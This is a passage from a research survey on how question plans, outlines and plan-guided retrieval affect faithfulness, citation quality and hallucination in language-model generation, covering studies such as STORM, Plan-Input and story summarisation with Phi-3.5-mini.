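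The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly the same result with a plan for Llama 3 8B on ASQA, but a recall of 55.9 without one, which reduces the gain from 21.3 points to 12.6. It also covers the other two ALCE datasets. The table gives correctness and then citation F1 for Llama 3 8B on all three.

| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
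|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no plan | 38.6 / 57.9 | 9.2 / 34.3 | 18.6 / 14.3 |
| Prompted, question plan | 40.8 / 69.9 | 10.5 / 45.2 | 3.4 / 26.2 |
| Front, fine-tuned to cite, no question plan | 42.8 / 72.0 | 9.8 / 51.2 | 9.5 / 27.6 |
| C2-Cite++, fine-tuned to cite, no question plan | 48.8 / 75.3 | 10.7 / 54.8 | 13.8 / 29.6 |

The prompted plan improved citations on every dataset, but two models fine-tuned without a plan produced even better citations. Another fine-tuned model in the same study, SynSciQA++, did worse than the prompted plan, with an average citation F1 of 32.8 compared with 47.1.

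On QAMPARI, the plan reduced correctness from 18.6 to 3.4. Yu and colleagues do not explain the drop. If they limited the plan to four sub-questions, as Shen and colleagues did, it would have been too short for QAMPARI's questions, which have 13 answers on average.

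## Headings and questions used to guide retrieval

The models in the previous sections received their sources before planning. A model that receives only a subject, such as a person's name, must also find sources, and it can use its plan to guide the search. It drafts headings or short descriptions of paragraphs, turns them into questions, searches for the answers and writes the text from what it finds.

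Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, tested this method on short biographies and descriptions of events. They suspect that a model hallucinates when the text calls for a fact that is in neither its memory nor its input. A biography normally includes a birthplace, for example. When the open model Falcon 180B wrote about the author Lorrie Moore from memory, it gave her birthplace as Glasgow, Kentucky, instead of Glens Falls, New York. If a plan prompts a search for the birthplace first, the model can use what the search finds instead of guessing.

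### From paragraph descriptions to searches

The method starts with a search for the subject's name. The model reads the results and describes what each paragraph will cover and what it should leave to the others. In a plan for the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo, the first paragraph covers the player's full name, nationality and hometown, with a warning not to include facts about Cristiano Ronaldo. The model then lists questions to answer in each paragraph. Each question has to make sense on its own because it also guides a second round of searches.

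The method has two variants, which use the new results differently. Variant A puts them in the same prompt used for a system without a plan. Variant B first passes each question to a separate model, which extracts an answer from the results. The final prompt then lists the questions with their answers, much like a 2022 blueprint, and includes an instruction to skip any question without a confident answer.

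The plan therefore has a new role. In the 2022 models the source d was fixed, and the plan could only guide the writing. Here the plan b also determines what the source contains. If x is the subject and D(b) is the collection of search results, variant A writes the text s with probability

p(s | x, D(b))

The writing prompt does not include the plan, so the plan can improve variant A only by finding better evidence.

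Godbole and colleagues chose four groups of subjects. A language model should be familiar with the 81 people and 233 events that have Wikipedia pages. It should be unfamiliar with the 106 members of academic organising committees, most of whom have no Wikipedia page, and the 52 news events from August 2023, which happened after the models' training data ended. The table shows results for text-unicorn-001, the larger of two Google models. Each cell gives the percentage of sentences that at least one retrieved passage supports, according to the entailment classifier from *TRUE*. The figure in brackets is the percentage of texts in which every sentence is supported.

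| Method | Researchers | People on Wikipedia | Events on Wikipedia | News events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 7.8 (0.0) | 20.3 (0.0) | 23.7 (1.0) | 9.9 (1.9) |
| One search | 87.4 (62.3) | 87.4 (63.8) | 88.5 (68.7) | 88.2 (67.3) |
| One search, twice as many results | 86.0 (63.2) | 84.0 (58.7) | 86.0 (67.5) | 85.8 (63.5) |
| Plan, variant A | 94.7 (85.2) | 94.3 (76.5) | 96.3 (88.3) | 96.7 (87.2) |
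| Plan, variant B | 93.8 (81.8) | 93.0 (70.0) | 94.1 (82.4) | 96.0 (82.7) |

Most of the improvement comes from searching at all, though the first row makes this gain look larger than it is. The classifier checked the texts written from memory against the results of a search for the subject's name, so it counted true statements as unsupported if those results didn't mention them. Compared with a single search, variant A cut the share of unsupported sentences by more than half in every group.

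The plan-based texts also seem to contain more information. Three annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, compared 25 of them with 25 texts that each drew on a single search. They found the plan-based text more informative in about 55% of pairs and the other text more informative in 17%. They were told to count distinct, relevant facts and to ignore whether the facts were true.

### Separating the plan from the extra searches

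A plan-based system retrieves more search results than a system that searches once, so the gains could come from the extra evidence alone. More results for the same query did not help text-unicorn-001 (third row of the table). But the plan also leads to new queries, and any new query might help.

Godbole and colleagues tested this on the news events. They skipped the paragraph descriptions and let the model write its questions directly from the first search results. The final prompt was the same in all three conditions.

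| Method | Sentences supported | Texts fully supported | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 88.21 | 67.31 | 96 |
| Second search, questions written without paragraph descriptions | 84.15 | 68.59 | 93 |
| Second search, questions written from paragraph descriptions | 96.68 | 87.18 | 101 |

Without the paragraph descriptions, the second search was useless or slightly harmful. This is the study's best evidence that the plan matters, though it comes from 52 events and one model. The difference could also come from more searching. The model writes a separate list of questions for each paragraph, so the version with descriptions probably sends more queries and collects more results. Godbole and colleagues don't report how many.

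Another test kept the plan but removed the second search, so variant B had to answer its questions from the first results. For people on Wikipedia, with the smaller model, text-bison-001, the second search raised sentence support by about five points. The full gain over a single search was 7.6 points, so the plan and the question-answer format account for the other two or three.

A larger collection of evidence also makes the test easier to pass, because each sentence needs only one supporting passage. When Godbole and colleagues checked the single-search texts about news events against the combined results of both methods, sentence support rose from 88.2% to 90.5%. Variant B scored 96.0% against the same evidence, so the easier test accounts for roughly a quarter of its lead over the original 88.2%.

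Copying may account for some of the rest. In variant B's texts, 94% of the word pairs also occurred in the combined search results, compared with 88% in the single-search texts. Ladhak and colleagues' warning about copying therefore applies here too, although a model can copy a relevant sentence only if its search has found it.

The benefit also depends on the model. With text-bison-001, variant B raised the share of fully supported texts by only two or three percentage points in three groups and lowered it in the fourth, partly because its texts were longer, so more sentences could lack support. With Mistral 7B, an open model, variant B supported 77.1% of sentences about people on Wikipedia, but a single search with twice as many results did almost as well, at 76.6%.

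In a test relevant to the 2022 deletion experiments, Godbole and colleagues removed unanswerable questions from variant B's prompt instead of telling the model to skip them. The share of fully supported texts fell from 82.7% to 76.9% for news events and from 81.8% to 79.3% for researchers, and the texts became slightly longer. A model may still write a birthplace when the question "Where was she born?" is removed from its prompt. An explicit note that the answer is missing seems to discourage this.

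### STORM

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces STORM, which asks questions first and then derives the headings from the answers.

STORM finds Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to invent up to five writers with different perspectives, plus one who covers basic facts. For an article on the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, a writer with an event planner's perspective might ask about transport and the budget, which a general reader would probably not think of. Each writer interviews an expert for up to five rounds. The same language model plays both roles, but the expert's answers come from web searches, with sources that Wikipedia considers unreliable filtered out. Each new question follows from earlier answers, so the writer can ask about information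 from the searches that the model did not already have.

Next, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the interviews. It then writes the article section by section. For each section, the program runs a second retrieval step, using the heading and subheadings as a query to select relevant passages from the sources STORM has already collected. The model then writes the section with citations.

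Shao and colleagues tested STORM on 100 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were too recent for the models to have seen in training. In the table, entity recall is the percentage of names in the Wikipedia article that also appear in the generated one. A language model graded coverage and organisation from 1 to 5.

| System | Entity recall | Coverage | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.08 | 4.16 | 4.60 |
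| One search | 7.57 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Outline, then a search for each section | 12.57 | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| STORM | 14.10 | 4.88 | 4.82 |
| STORM without the outline | 7.39 | 4.37 | 4.87 |

Removing the outline nearly halved entity recall, even though the model still had the interviews. Shao and colleagues state that every measure got worse, but the organisation grade rose slightly. Without an outline, the model writes the whole article in one go, which probably makes it shorter and leaves room for fewer names.

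None of these measures shows whether the outline reduces hallucination. A classifier judged that the cited passages supported 84.83% of STORM's sentences, but Shao and colleagues don't report this figure for the version without an outline or for any other system.

Experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM with the simpler outline system on 20 subjects, with two editors rating each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated STORM significantly higher for organisation (4.00 against 3.25). STORM also scored higher for coverage, but the difference was not quite significant (4.00 against 3.58). The two systems scored about the same for verifiability (3.80 against 3.85), so better questions did not make the articles more reliable.

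Broader research can also introduce errors. STORM collected about 100 sources per article, compared with 54 without the perspectives and 40 without the interviews, and some of its errors came from connecting sources that have little to do with each other. When one of the researchers checked the unsupported sentences in ten articles, the most common fault was an unjustified link between pieces of information. The table gives an example of each type of error.

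| Fault | What STORM wrote | What the cited source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified link | Religion has always been the most important part of life in the town of Lahaina | A discussion of religion in Hawaii that never mentions Lahaina |
| Inaccurate paraphrase | The Crimean Bridge was complete in June 2020 | The bridge opened to freight trains in June 2020; a passenger train had crossed it in 2019 |
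| Irrelevant source | People have compared the performance of LK-99, a supposed superconductor, with that of a video game | A guide to the game's performance on PCs |

The last error may have come from the headings. STORM selects passages that are similar in meaning to a heading, so a heading about performance could match a page about the performance of a game.

Writing section by section from many sources can also produce contradictions. STORM's article about the drummer Taylor Hawkins says that he had two younger siblings, including a sister named Heather. Two paragraphs later, in the same section, it says that "his older sister Heather" looked after the family. The two sentences cite different web pages, so a checker that compares each sentence only with its own citation could accept both.

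### Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026

*Plan-and-Refine in RAG* (Salemi, Samarinas and Zamani, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of planning. It compares the same small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, with and without a plan, using the same search tool. The plan lists up to five aspects of a question, each with a search query and a reason for including it. A fixed total of k documents is divided equally among the plan's |p| aspects, so each gets k/|p|. This prevents the plan from gaining an advantage just by adding queries to retrieve more documents, although the researchers chose the baseline's document limit separately.

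The study used two sets of open-ended questions, 179 from the TREC Web Track and 200 from ANTIQUE. In the table, coverage is the percentage of relevant subtopics that an answer addresses. A language model chose the subtopics. Support, which the researchers call factuality, is the percentage of the answer's claims that an entailment classifier could verify in the document collection.

| System | TREC coverage | TREC support | ANTIQUE coverage | ANTIQUE support |
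|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no plan | 50.8 | 67.2 | 54.6 | 59.0 |
| Search with an untrained plan | 66.7 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| Search with a trained plan | not tested | not tested | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| Full system | not tested | not tested | 63.2 | 62.4 |

The untrained plan raised coverage on both sets but lowered support by about four points, the opposite of what Godbole and colleagues found. Salemi and colleagues report no significance test for the drop. The coverage gain on TREC also falls from 15.9 points to 5.4 when people choose the subtopics and label the documents, perhaps because a language model's list of subtopics resembles a language model's plan.

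The prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Godbole and colleagues told their model to use "only facts in the given text". Salemi and colleagues told theirs that it could use the documents and should cover every aspect in the plan. On TREC the limit was five documents, so a plan with five aspects had one document for each. If that document was unhelpful, the model still had to write something about the aspect and could do so from memory. In terms of the faithfulness formula, the plan added claims without adding enough evidence to support them.

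Training the planner recovered most of the lost support. For each training question, the researchers sampled 32 plans, generated an answer from each and trained the planner on the plans that led to the highest-scoring answers. The full system also writes answers from several plans, revises them repeatedly and uses another model to choose the best. Only these additional steps raised support above the level without a plan. The researchers used the same measure to train and evaluate these components. However, human judges also preferred the full system's factual accuracy in 35% of cases and the best baseline's in 9%, with the rest tied.

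Question-first writing can likewise cover more of the wanted facts while supporting fewer of its sentences. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, which generates question-answer pairs from retrieved documents, keeps the best 20 and finds one cited sentence for each. Crucible covered 58.4% of the facts that human assessors wanted in a report, compared with 50.8% for BulletPoints, a system that extracts its content from documents. But only 59.5% of Crucible's citations supported their sentences, compared with 83.5% for BulletPoints. An extra verification step raised Crucible's figure to 93.2%, but that step uses prompts from the software that calculates the score, and Dietz and colleagues warn that this circularity may explain the result.

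Tests of automated literature reviews mostly compare different kinds of outline, not writing with and without one. In *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (2025), replacing a repeatedly revised outline with one from a single round of retrieval reduced citation recall the most of the three changes tested. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) found that repeated outlining improved coverage and structure on five topics. Its reported gains in citation recall came instead from detailed notes on each paper, which raised recall from 0.59 to 0.71, and a final review, which raised it to 0.77.

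### When a heading presupposes something false

A question can contain a false premise, such as the 2022 blueprint's question about the year in which *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize. A system that uses this question as a search query will probably find pages about the novel and pages about the prize, many of them containing years. A model that extracts answers may pick one of these years, and the text will then report a win that never happened. The search results look relevant and may not reveal the mistake.

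Some plans contain false premises. Godbole and colleagues print part of a plan that Mistral 7B wrote about the pharaoh Ramesses IV. It describes him as his father's second son, but also as becoming crown prince after his four older brothers died. At least one of these statements must be wrong, and any question based on it would carry the error into the search.

A heading can also mislead by implying there is something relevant to say under it. For the question "Why is switching schools so depressing?", one of the plans in Salemi and colleagues' study included the "philosophical and ethical considerations of school changes", with data security and exploitation as examples. The first draft warned that schools might exploit students' personal information. The revised answer dropped that warning but kept a passage on data security, and the system chose this answer as its best.

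*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that the initial outline substantially influences later searches and the quality of the final report, so the study gave every version of its system the same one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, adopt an assumption early and then treat later results as confirmation of it. Summarising can be more error-prone than planning, however. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes through three research systems and found them in 22.0% of a planner's output, compared with 62.0% for a component that summarises all the documents found for a query.

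Models are unreliable at checking a question's premises before searching, which would be the obvious safeguard. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions in users' questions. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In one test in *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025), a detector using the questions' original wording was 91% accurate but caught only 38% of the false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak verification of presuppositions also makes a system worse at answering questions in general.

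Whether a system searches before writing its outline also matters. Godbole and colleagues search first, so the model can base its headings on evidence. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plans first, because early results can pull a plan towards details that are easy to find but irrelevant. Its system checks the outline for gaps and ambiguous questions without searching, so it has no outside evidence against a false premise. It then searches until it has enough evidence for each question. If a question rests on a false premise, the system may keep searching for an answer instead of dropping the question.

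Systems that revise their outlines as evidence arrives can correct such a heading later. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) tested revision by switching it off. The quality score for its reports fell from 48.27 to 43.09, but citation accuracy fell only from 62.20% to 58.11%. The study attributes the smaller drop to the retrieved evidence still supporting the badly framed claims the system had fetched it for.

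## Questions without answers in summaries for lay readers

The systems described so far are designed to limit a text to what its sources support. A summary of a scientific paper for the general public can't be limited that strictly, because its readers need explanations that the paper leaves out. Liu and colleagues built a blueprint model for such summaries. The model's plans contain only questions, each marking a place where the summary should explain something.

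One of their papers reports that the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, uses feedback from the body to adjust the timing of the next movement in a learned sequence. The summary's human writer repeats this finding, then adds an idea of their own by asking readers to imagine a coach who watches a move and gives tips for the next one.

Liu and colleagues found that explanations make up about 19% of lay summaries from the journal eLife and 18% of those from the publisher PLOS, compared with 5% to 6% of summaries written for experts and about 5% of the papers themselves.

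### From explanations to questions

Liu and colleagues used a discourse parser called DMRST to find the explanations in reference summaries. It applies Rhetorical Structure Theory, which divides a text into units (clauses or short sentences) and links them in a tree. A link usually joins a central unit to a supporting one and has a label, such as contrast or condition. Liu and colleagues count a supporting unit as an explanation if the label belongs to one of these four categories, out of 18: background, elaboration, explanation or comparison. They call the central unit the target.

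GPT-4o then writes the question that each explanation implicitly answers, in line with the theory of questions under discussion. The cerebellum summary has three question-explanation pairs, condensed here.

| Target | Explanation | Question in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The cerebellum uses feedback to time movements | Imagine a coach who gives tips after each move | How does the cerebellum use feedback to time a series of movements? |
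| Researchers trained rabbits to blink on cue and tested whether one blink could trigger the next | The rabbits blinked again in response to their own first blink | How does the cerebellum turn one blink into the cue for another? |
| The rabbits learned to add further blinks | A blink of one eye could trigger a blink of the other | How can a blink in one eye trigger a blink in the other eye? |

Only the coach is an explanation in the everyday sense. The other two are experimental results, which the paper should support, so 19% is too high an estimate of how much outside material these summaries contain.

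The third question is also odd, because Liu and colleagues state that GPT-4o writes each question from the target and the text before it, but nothing before the third explanation mentions a second eye. GPT-4o may have had access to the explanations. If so, the questions contain some of the answers' content, and a planner trained on them can also put false content into a question.

Liu and colleagues leave answers out of their plans because a name or noun phrase can't express an analogy. As a result, 66.4% of their questions are "how" or "why" questions, and 23.2% begin with "what" or "who", compared with 82.2% in a blueprint built around phrases.

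### One model or two

Liu and colleagues trained two versions, both from Mistral 7B. Plan-Output writes the questions and then the summary in one pass, as the 2022 end-to-end model does, but leaves out the answers. It learns p(b, s | d), where d is the paper, b is the questions and s is the summary.

Plan-Input uses two separately trained copies of Mistral. The planner learns to predict the questions from the paper, p(b | d). The writer learns to generate the summary from the paper with the questions added to the input, p(s | d, b). In training, the writer receives questions derived from the reference summary, but for a new paper it uses the questions the planner predicts.

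For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral without a plan and rebuilt the multi-task blueprint model of Narayan and colleagues, in which the answers are mostly named entities. They again used GPT-4o to prepare the training questions for this phrase-level blueprint. They did not test the iterative design, which was the most faithful in 2022.

The table shows three scores for each dataset. SummaC compares the summary with the paper, and a second version of SummaC can also use Wikipedia. VeriScore measures factuality by having GPT-4o extract claims from the summary and check them against outside sources. The SciNews dataset pairs papers with news reports about them.

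| Summaries | SciNews | eLife | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 64.10 / 69.73 / 0.56 | 58.31 / 62.33 / 0.58 | 60.02 / 75.25 / 0.57 |
| Phrase-level blueprint | 72.35 / 75.18 / 0.62 | 60.31 / 65.44 / 0.62 | 62.22 / 77.67 / 0.63 |
| Plan-Output | 72.29 / 75.03 / 0.67 | 61.33 / 68.21 / 0.70 | 62.25 / 77.79 / 0.74 |
| Plan-Input | 72.40 / 75.38 / 0.71 | 61.35 / 68.28 / 0.75 | 62.27 / 77.95 / 0.72 |
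| Human references | 45.08 / 81.94 / 0.81 | 49.38 / 82.28 / 0.83 | 53.43 / 84.71 / 0.87 |

Plan-Input's SummaC score is 8.3 points above the model without a plan on SciNews, 3.0 on eLife and 2.3 on PLOS, all significant differences. But the phrase-level blueprint achieves most of these gains. Plan-Input beats it by only 0.05 points on SciNews and PLOS, which is not significant, and by 1.0 on eLife. These results suggest that a question plan makes summaries more faithful to the paper, but that asking about explanations rather than entities adds little. Plan-Input's advantage over the phrase-level blueprint is clearer on VeriScore, at 0.09 to 0.13.

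Unlike most of the 2022 models, Plan-Input made its gains without losing content. Its summaries were slightly longer than those written without a plan and had slightly higher ROUGE scores.

### When a good explanation counts as a hallucination

The human references score lower for faithfulness on source-only SummaC than the summaries of every fine-tuned model. On SciNews they score lower even than Mistral without fine-tuning, at 46.11. SummaC checks whether the paper supports a sentence, so the references lose points for material from outside the paper, such as the coach, a definition of a technical term or the history of a disease. Their low scores therefore don't show that the journalists invented more than the models did.

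Liu and colleagues' version of SummaC gives such sentences a second chance. If the paper's entailment score for a sentence is below 0.5, a program retrieves Wikipedia articles and scores the sentence against them. With e(x, sᵢ) as the score for sentence sᵢ given text x, and W as any retrieved article, the new score for a sentence that failed is

max( e(d, sᵢ), max over W of e(W, sᵢ) )

After the second check, the human references have the highest scores on all three datasets. The check closes about two thirds of the gap between the references' original scores and a perfect 100 on every dataset. For Plan-Input, it closes 11% of the gap on SciNews, 18% on eLife and 42% on PLOS. The information people add from outside the paper is apparently often true and easy to confirm, whereas the check doesn't confirm most of the models' unsupported sentences.

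The Wikipedia check can raise a score but never lower it, so false sentences get extra chances to pass. It also mixes faithfulness with factuality. If a paper overturns a common belief and the summary repeats that belief as the paper's finding, Wikipedia may well support the sentence. A sentence that combines a new result with a background fact can fail both checks, because neither the paper nor Wikipedia supports all of it. Wikipedia is also unlikely to confirm an analogy, such as one comparing the cerebellum to a coach, because analogies are apt or misleading rather than true or false. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such additions need finer judgements by people or language models.

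Newer evaluation methods separate restatements of the source from added explanations before checking them. In *ReLay* (2026), a language model breaks a medical summary into single claims and sorts them into these two groups. A second model compares the restatements with the source abstract, and the explanations with evidence retrieved from the medical database PubMed. Each claim gets 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The average for restatements measures faithfulness, and the average for explanations measures factuality.

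Retrieving outside evidence for explanations depends on correctly distinguishing them from restatements of the source. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which uses this approach, reports that confusing the two leads to mismatched evidence and to questions that the evidence can't answer. The method may also miss wrong numbers, which is a serious weakness for summaries of scientific results.

### Which sentences need a question

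Liu and colleagues retrained Plan-Input with questions about other parts of the reference summaries. The scores in the table are VeriScore, and K is the average number of explanations per summary (8 for SciNews, 4 for eLife and 2 for PLOS).

| Units that receive a question | SciNews | eLife | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| None (no plan) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
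| First K | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Last K | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| K at random | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All except explanations | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A plan with the wrong questions was usually worse than no plan. Liu and colleagues write that asking about every unit was marginally better than no plan on all three datasets, but it had a lower VeriScore than no plan on each of them.

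The comparison with questions about the first K units of the summary is the most useful, because it keeps the number of questions about the same. Choosing random units does too, but no planner can learn to predict a random choice, and a plan for all the units is several times longer. Questions about the first K units had almost no effect on average, so the gain doesn't come simply from planning a few questions.

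Liu and colleagues do not report SummaC for these versions, so the effect on faithfulness to the source paper is unknown. VeriScore may be biased toward plans that ask for explanations if those plans lead to textbook facts, which are easy to confirm from outside sources.

The plans were much less useful to a model without fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained planner's questions as instructions to a Mistral model that had not been fine-tuned, VeriScore rose from 0.43 to 0.46 on SciNews, from 0.39 to 0.42 on eLife and from 0.41 to 0.48 on PLOS. With a fine-tuned writer, the plans raised VeriScore by 0.15 to 0.17.

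They also tested how well Plan-Input tolerates errors in the plan. It still did reasonably well on ROUGE when they replaced some of the real questions with irrelevant ones, but much worse when they replaced all of them. With every discourse parser they tried, ROUGE was higher than without a plan. They measured only ROUGE, so these tests don't show whether a bad question makes the model hallucinate.

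Removing all the questions linked to one category of explanation from a finished plan cut that category's share of the summary by 70% to 94%. On SciNews, for example, comparisons fell from 2.60% of the units to 0.33%. This shows that the plan affects which kinds of explanation the model includes, but the experiment didn't test whether the explanations were correct.

### Why the separate planner did not fail

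Plan-Input has nearly the same structure as the two-stage model of 2022. In both, the summariser receives the source and the plan. The 2022 model's summaries were much less faithful than those of a model without a plan, which Narayan and colleagues blamed on poor blueprints from the first stage. By contrast, Liu and colleagues suggest that training the two stages of their own system separately makes summarising easier, but they don't test this. Plan-Input and Plan-Output differ by at most 0.11 points on SummaC, and Plan-Output has the higher VeriScore on PLOS. So separate training did little harm here, but it isn't clear that it helped.

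The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the plan has no answers. A writing model trained on question-answer pairs from reference summaries learns to use the answers in its plan. When a planner later supplies a wrong answer, the model repeats it. A model trained on questions alone has to find the answers elsewhere, so a mediocre plan does less damage.

Two other differences could matter. Liu and colleagues' plans have about two to eight questions, while the 2022 blueprints had 8 to 28 question-answer pairs. Mistral had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the older LongT5 had to learn what a blueprint was from the training examples. The poor results for plans that cover every unit fit the idea that shorter plans are safer, but even those plans did far less damage than the 2022 two-stage model. Separating these explanations would require training Plan-Input on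 question-answer pairs, or the 2022 pipeline on questions alone.

Indirect evidence suggests that separate steps can work with newer models. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) prompted models to pick out important sentences and then summarise from them, in either one call or two. On long government reports, Qwen3-8B scored 65.73 on SummaC with two calls, 46.54 with one and 47.97 without a plan. On meeting transcripts, the three scores were within two points of each other. Results were also less clear for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored higher on SummaC with two calls but had a larger share of supported claims with one (88.45% against 83.38%). A plan made of source sentences also differs greatly from a list of questions, because the model can stay faithful by copying the plan.

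### What readers found

Students of computer science and computational linguistics rated summaries of 15 papers on a scale of 1 to 5, and three students rated each summary. Liu (2026) reports the average ratings in *Discourse-Grounded Text Generation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study.

| Summaries | Faithfulness | Accuracy of explanations | Usefulness of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
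| Human references | 4.81 | 4.90 | 4.81 |
| Plan-Input | 4.73 | 4.71 | 4.68 |
| Phrase-level blueprint | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.57 |
| No plan | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.33 |

Plan-Input's explanations were significantly more useful than those of the other models. Liu and colleagues report no such advantage for faithfulness or for the accuracy of explanations, though 15 papers are too few to detect a small difference. GPT-4o also graded the complete test sets and rated Plan-Input significantly more faithful than the other models on SciNews, but not on eLife or PLOS.

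The student raters may have been too generous. They left six explanations they couldn't judge to specialists with doctorates, who gave the three by GPT-4o an average of 2.33 for accuracy, far below the 4.44 GPT-4o received from the students. These were probably the hardest cases, but a lay reader is also least likely to notice a mistake in them.

A summary about the protein Musashi-1 shows how serious the remaining errors can be. According to the human reference, reducing the protein in colon tumours slows their growth, and mice without it die shortly after birth. In Plan-Input's summary, reducing it makes the tumours grow faster, and the mice survive into adulthood. Liu and colleagues say their models avoid a false claim made by the model without a plan, that oleic acid permanently destroys the protein. But in Plan-Output's summary, the acid causes the protein "to break down".

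Plan-Input's plan for this summary included the question of what effect reducing Musashi-1 has on colon tumours. The question is sensible, and the paper presumably contains the answer, so the answerability check from the 2022 deletion experiments would have kept it. For the cerebellum paper, Plan-Output generated the question of what the cerebellum's role could be compared to, and the answer in the summary was a coach. The check would probably have deleted that question, because the answer isn't in the paper.

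## No gain on long stories with small models

Planning did not make summaries of short stories more faithful when Grenander and colleagues tested it on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They wanted to help small models, which are cheap to run and retrain but hallucinate often. They chose fiction because a summariser has to work out who the characters are and when events happen.

One of their stories follows two explorers, Captain Linden and Split Campbell, on an inhabited planet. Phi's summary without a plan treats the natives' leader and a man in a red sash as two people, when they are the same person. It also invents a scene in which the explorers sound their ship's siren again to repel an attack, and it places Linden's gift of a musical medallion much too late. A blueprint of names and dates would not prevent the last error, because "What does Linden give Tomboldo? A medallion"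 is correct wherever the gift appears in the summary. Grenander and colleagues therefore tested plans made of story events as well as question-answer blueprints.

### Three plans and two ways of training

To create the blueprints, they reimplemented Google's method with different components. SpaCy finds the names, dates and quantities in a reference summary, and MixQG, a 3-billion-parameter question generator, writes a question for each. The round-trip, rheme and coverage filters then shorten the list of question-answer pairs.

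For the event plans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lists the main events of the reference summary in sentences of three to ten words, such as "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious." The sentences leave out most details because models often get details wrong. A third type of plan attaches question-answer pairs to the events. In Grenander and colleagues' example, there are only two pairs for 14 events. One is about Linden being unconscious for a few weeks. The other, "What does Linden not know about?" with the answer "the Serpent River", is little help to a writer.

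Claude prepares plans only for training. In the end-to-end version, Phi has to write its own plan for a new story and then the summary, as in the 2022 work. The multi-task version treats planning and summarising as separate tasks and writes no plan when it summarises a new story, so any benefit has to come from what it learned in training. The Google model of the same name wrote a list of answers before each summary.

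The stories come from SQuALITY, a dataset with only 50 training stories and four reference summaries for each. The stories average about 7,600 tokens and the summaries 591. The researchers also used SummScreen-FD, the television transcripts from the 2022 study, which has 3,673 training examples and summaries averaging 114 tokens.

### Automatic scores that disagree

Each cell gives AlignScore, QAFactEval and FineSurE, with ROUGE-1 in brackets. Higher is better for all four.

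| Model | SQuALITY | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 53.22 / 1.83 / 66.3 (51.47) | 45.27 / 1.82 / 44.0 (31.50) |
| Blueprint, end-to-end | 57.30 / 1.75 / 63.4 (40.82) | 49.15 / 1.88 / 55.8 (26.62) |
| Blueprint, multi-task | 53.85 / 1.76 / 67.4 (51.54) | 46.23 / 1.77 / 45.7 (31.45) |
| Events, end-to-end | 52.38 / 1.63 / 61.3 (39.10) | 46.49 / 1.66 / 44.3 (29.34) |
| Events, multi-task | 52.25 / 1.78 / 66.1 (51.66) | 47.02 / 1.84 / 47.0 (31.98) |
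| Events and blueprint, end-to-end | 51.86 / 1.96 / 57.8 (37.38) | 46.16 / 1.66 / 40.3 (28.83) |
| Events and blueprint, multi-task | 54.39 / 2.21 / 67.1 (50.57) | 45.93 / 1.85 / 46.2 (31.58) |

On SQuALITY, the end-to-end blueprint model has the best AlignScore but does worse than the model without a plan on the other two faithfulness measures, QAFactEval and FineSurE. Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own summaries of the stories are also mixed. They beat every model in the table on AlignScore (59.76) and FineSurE (91.8) but have the lowest QAFactEval score (1.42). Claude was also the judge for FineSurE, so its score there is a rating of its own summaries.

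The results on SummScreen are less negative than the study's overall conclusion. The end-to-end blueprint model beats the model without a plan on all three measures, by almost 12 points on FineSurE. Grenander and colleagues suspect that its summaries scored well on FineSurE because they were very short, and the drop in ROUGE fits this explanation. But nobody checked the SummScreen summaries by hand, so it is unclear whether the gain is real.

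### What two readers found

Two of the researchers read five SQuALITY stories, listed the main events of each and broke the models' summaries into individual claims. In the table, faithfulness is the percentage of a summary's claims that the story supports. Coverage is the percentage of the story's main events that the summary includes, and grounding is the percentage of the plan's points that the summary includes.

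| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 75.33 | 46.82 | – |
| Blueprint, end-to-end | 67.99 | 36.82 | 70.00 |
| Blueprint, multi-task | 78.41 | 56.36 | 14.00 |
| Events, end-to-end | 74.09 | 43.15 | 91.68 |
| Events, multi-task | 74.15 | 57.01 | 71.92 |
| Events and blueprint, end-to-end | 71.26 | 37.71 | 97.78 |
| Events and blueprint, multi-task | 77.39 | 64.10 | 64.79 |

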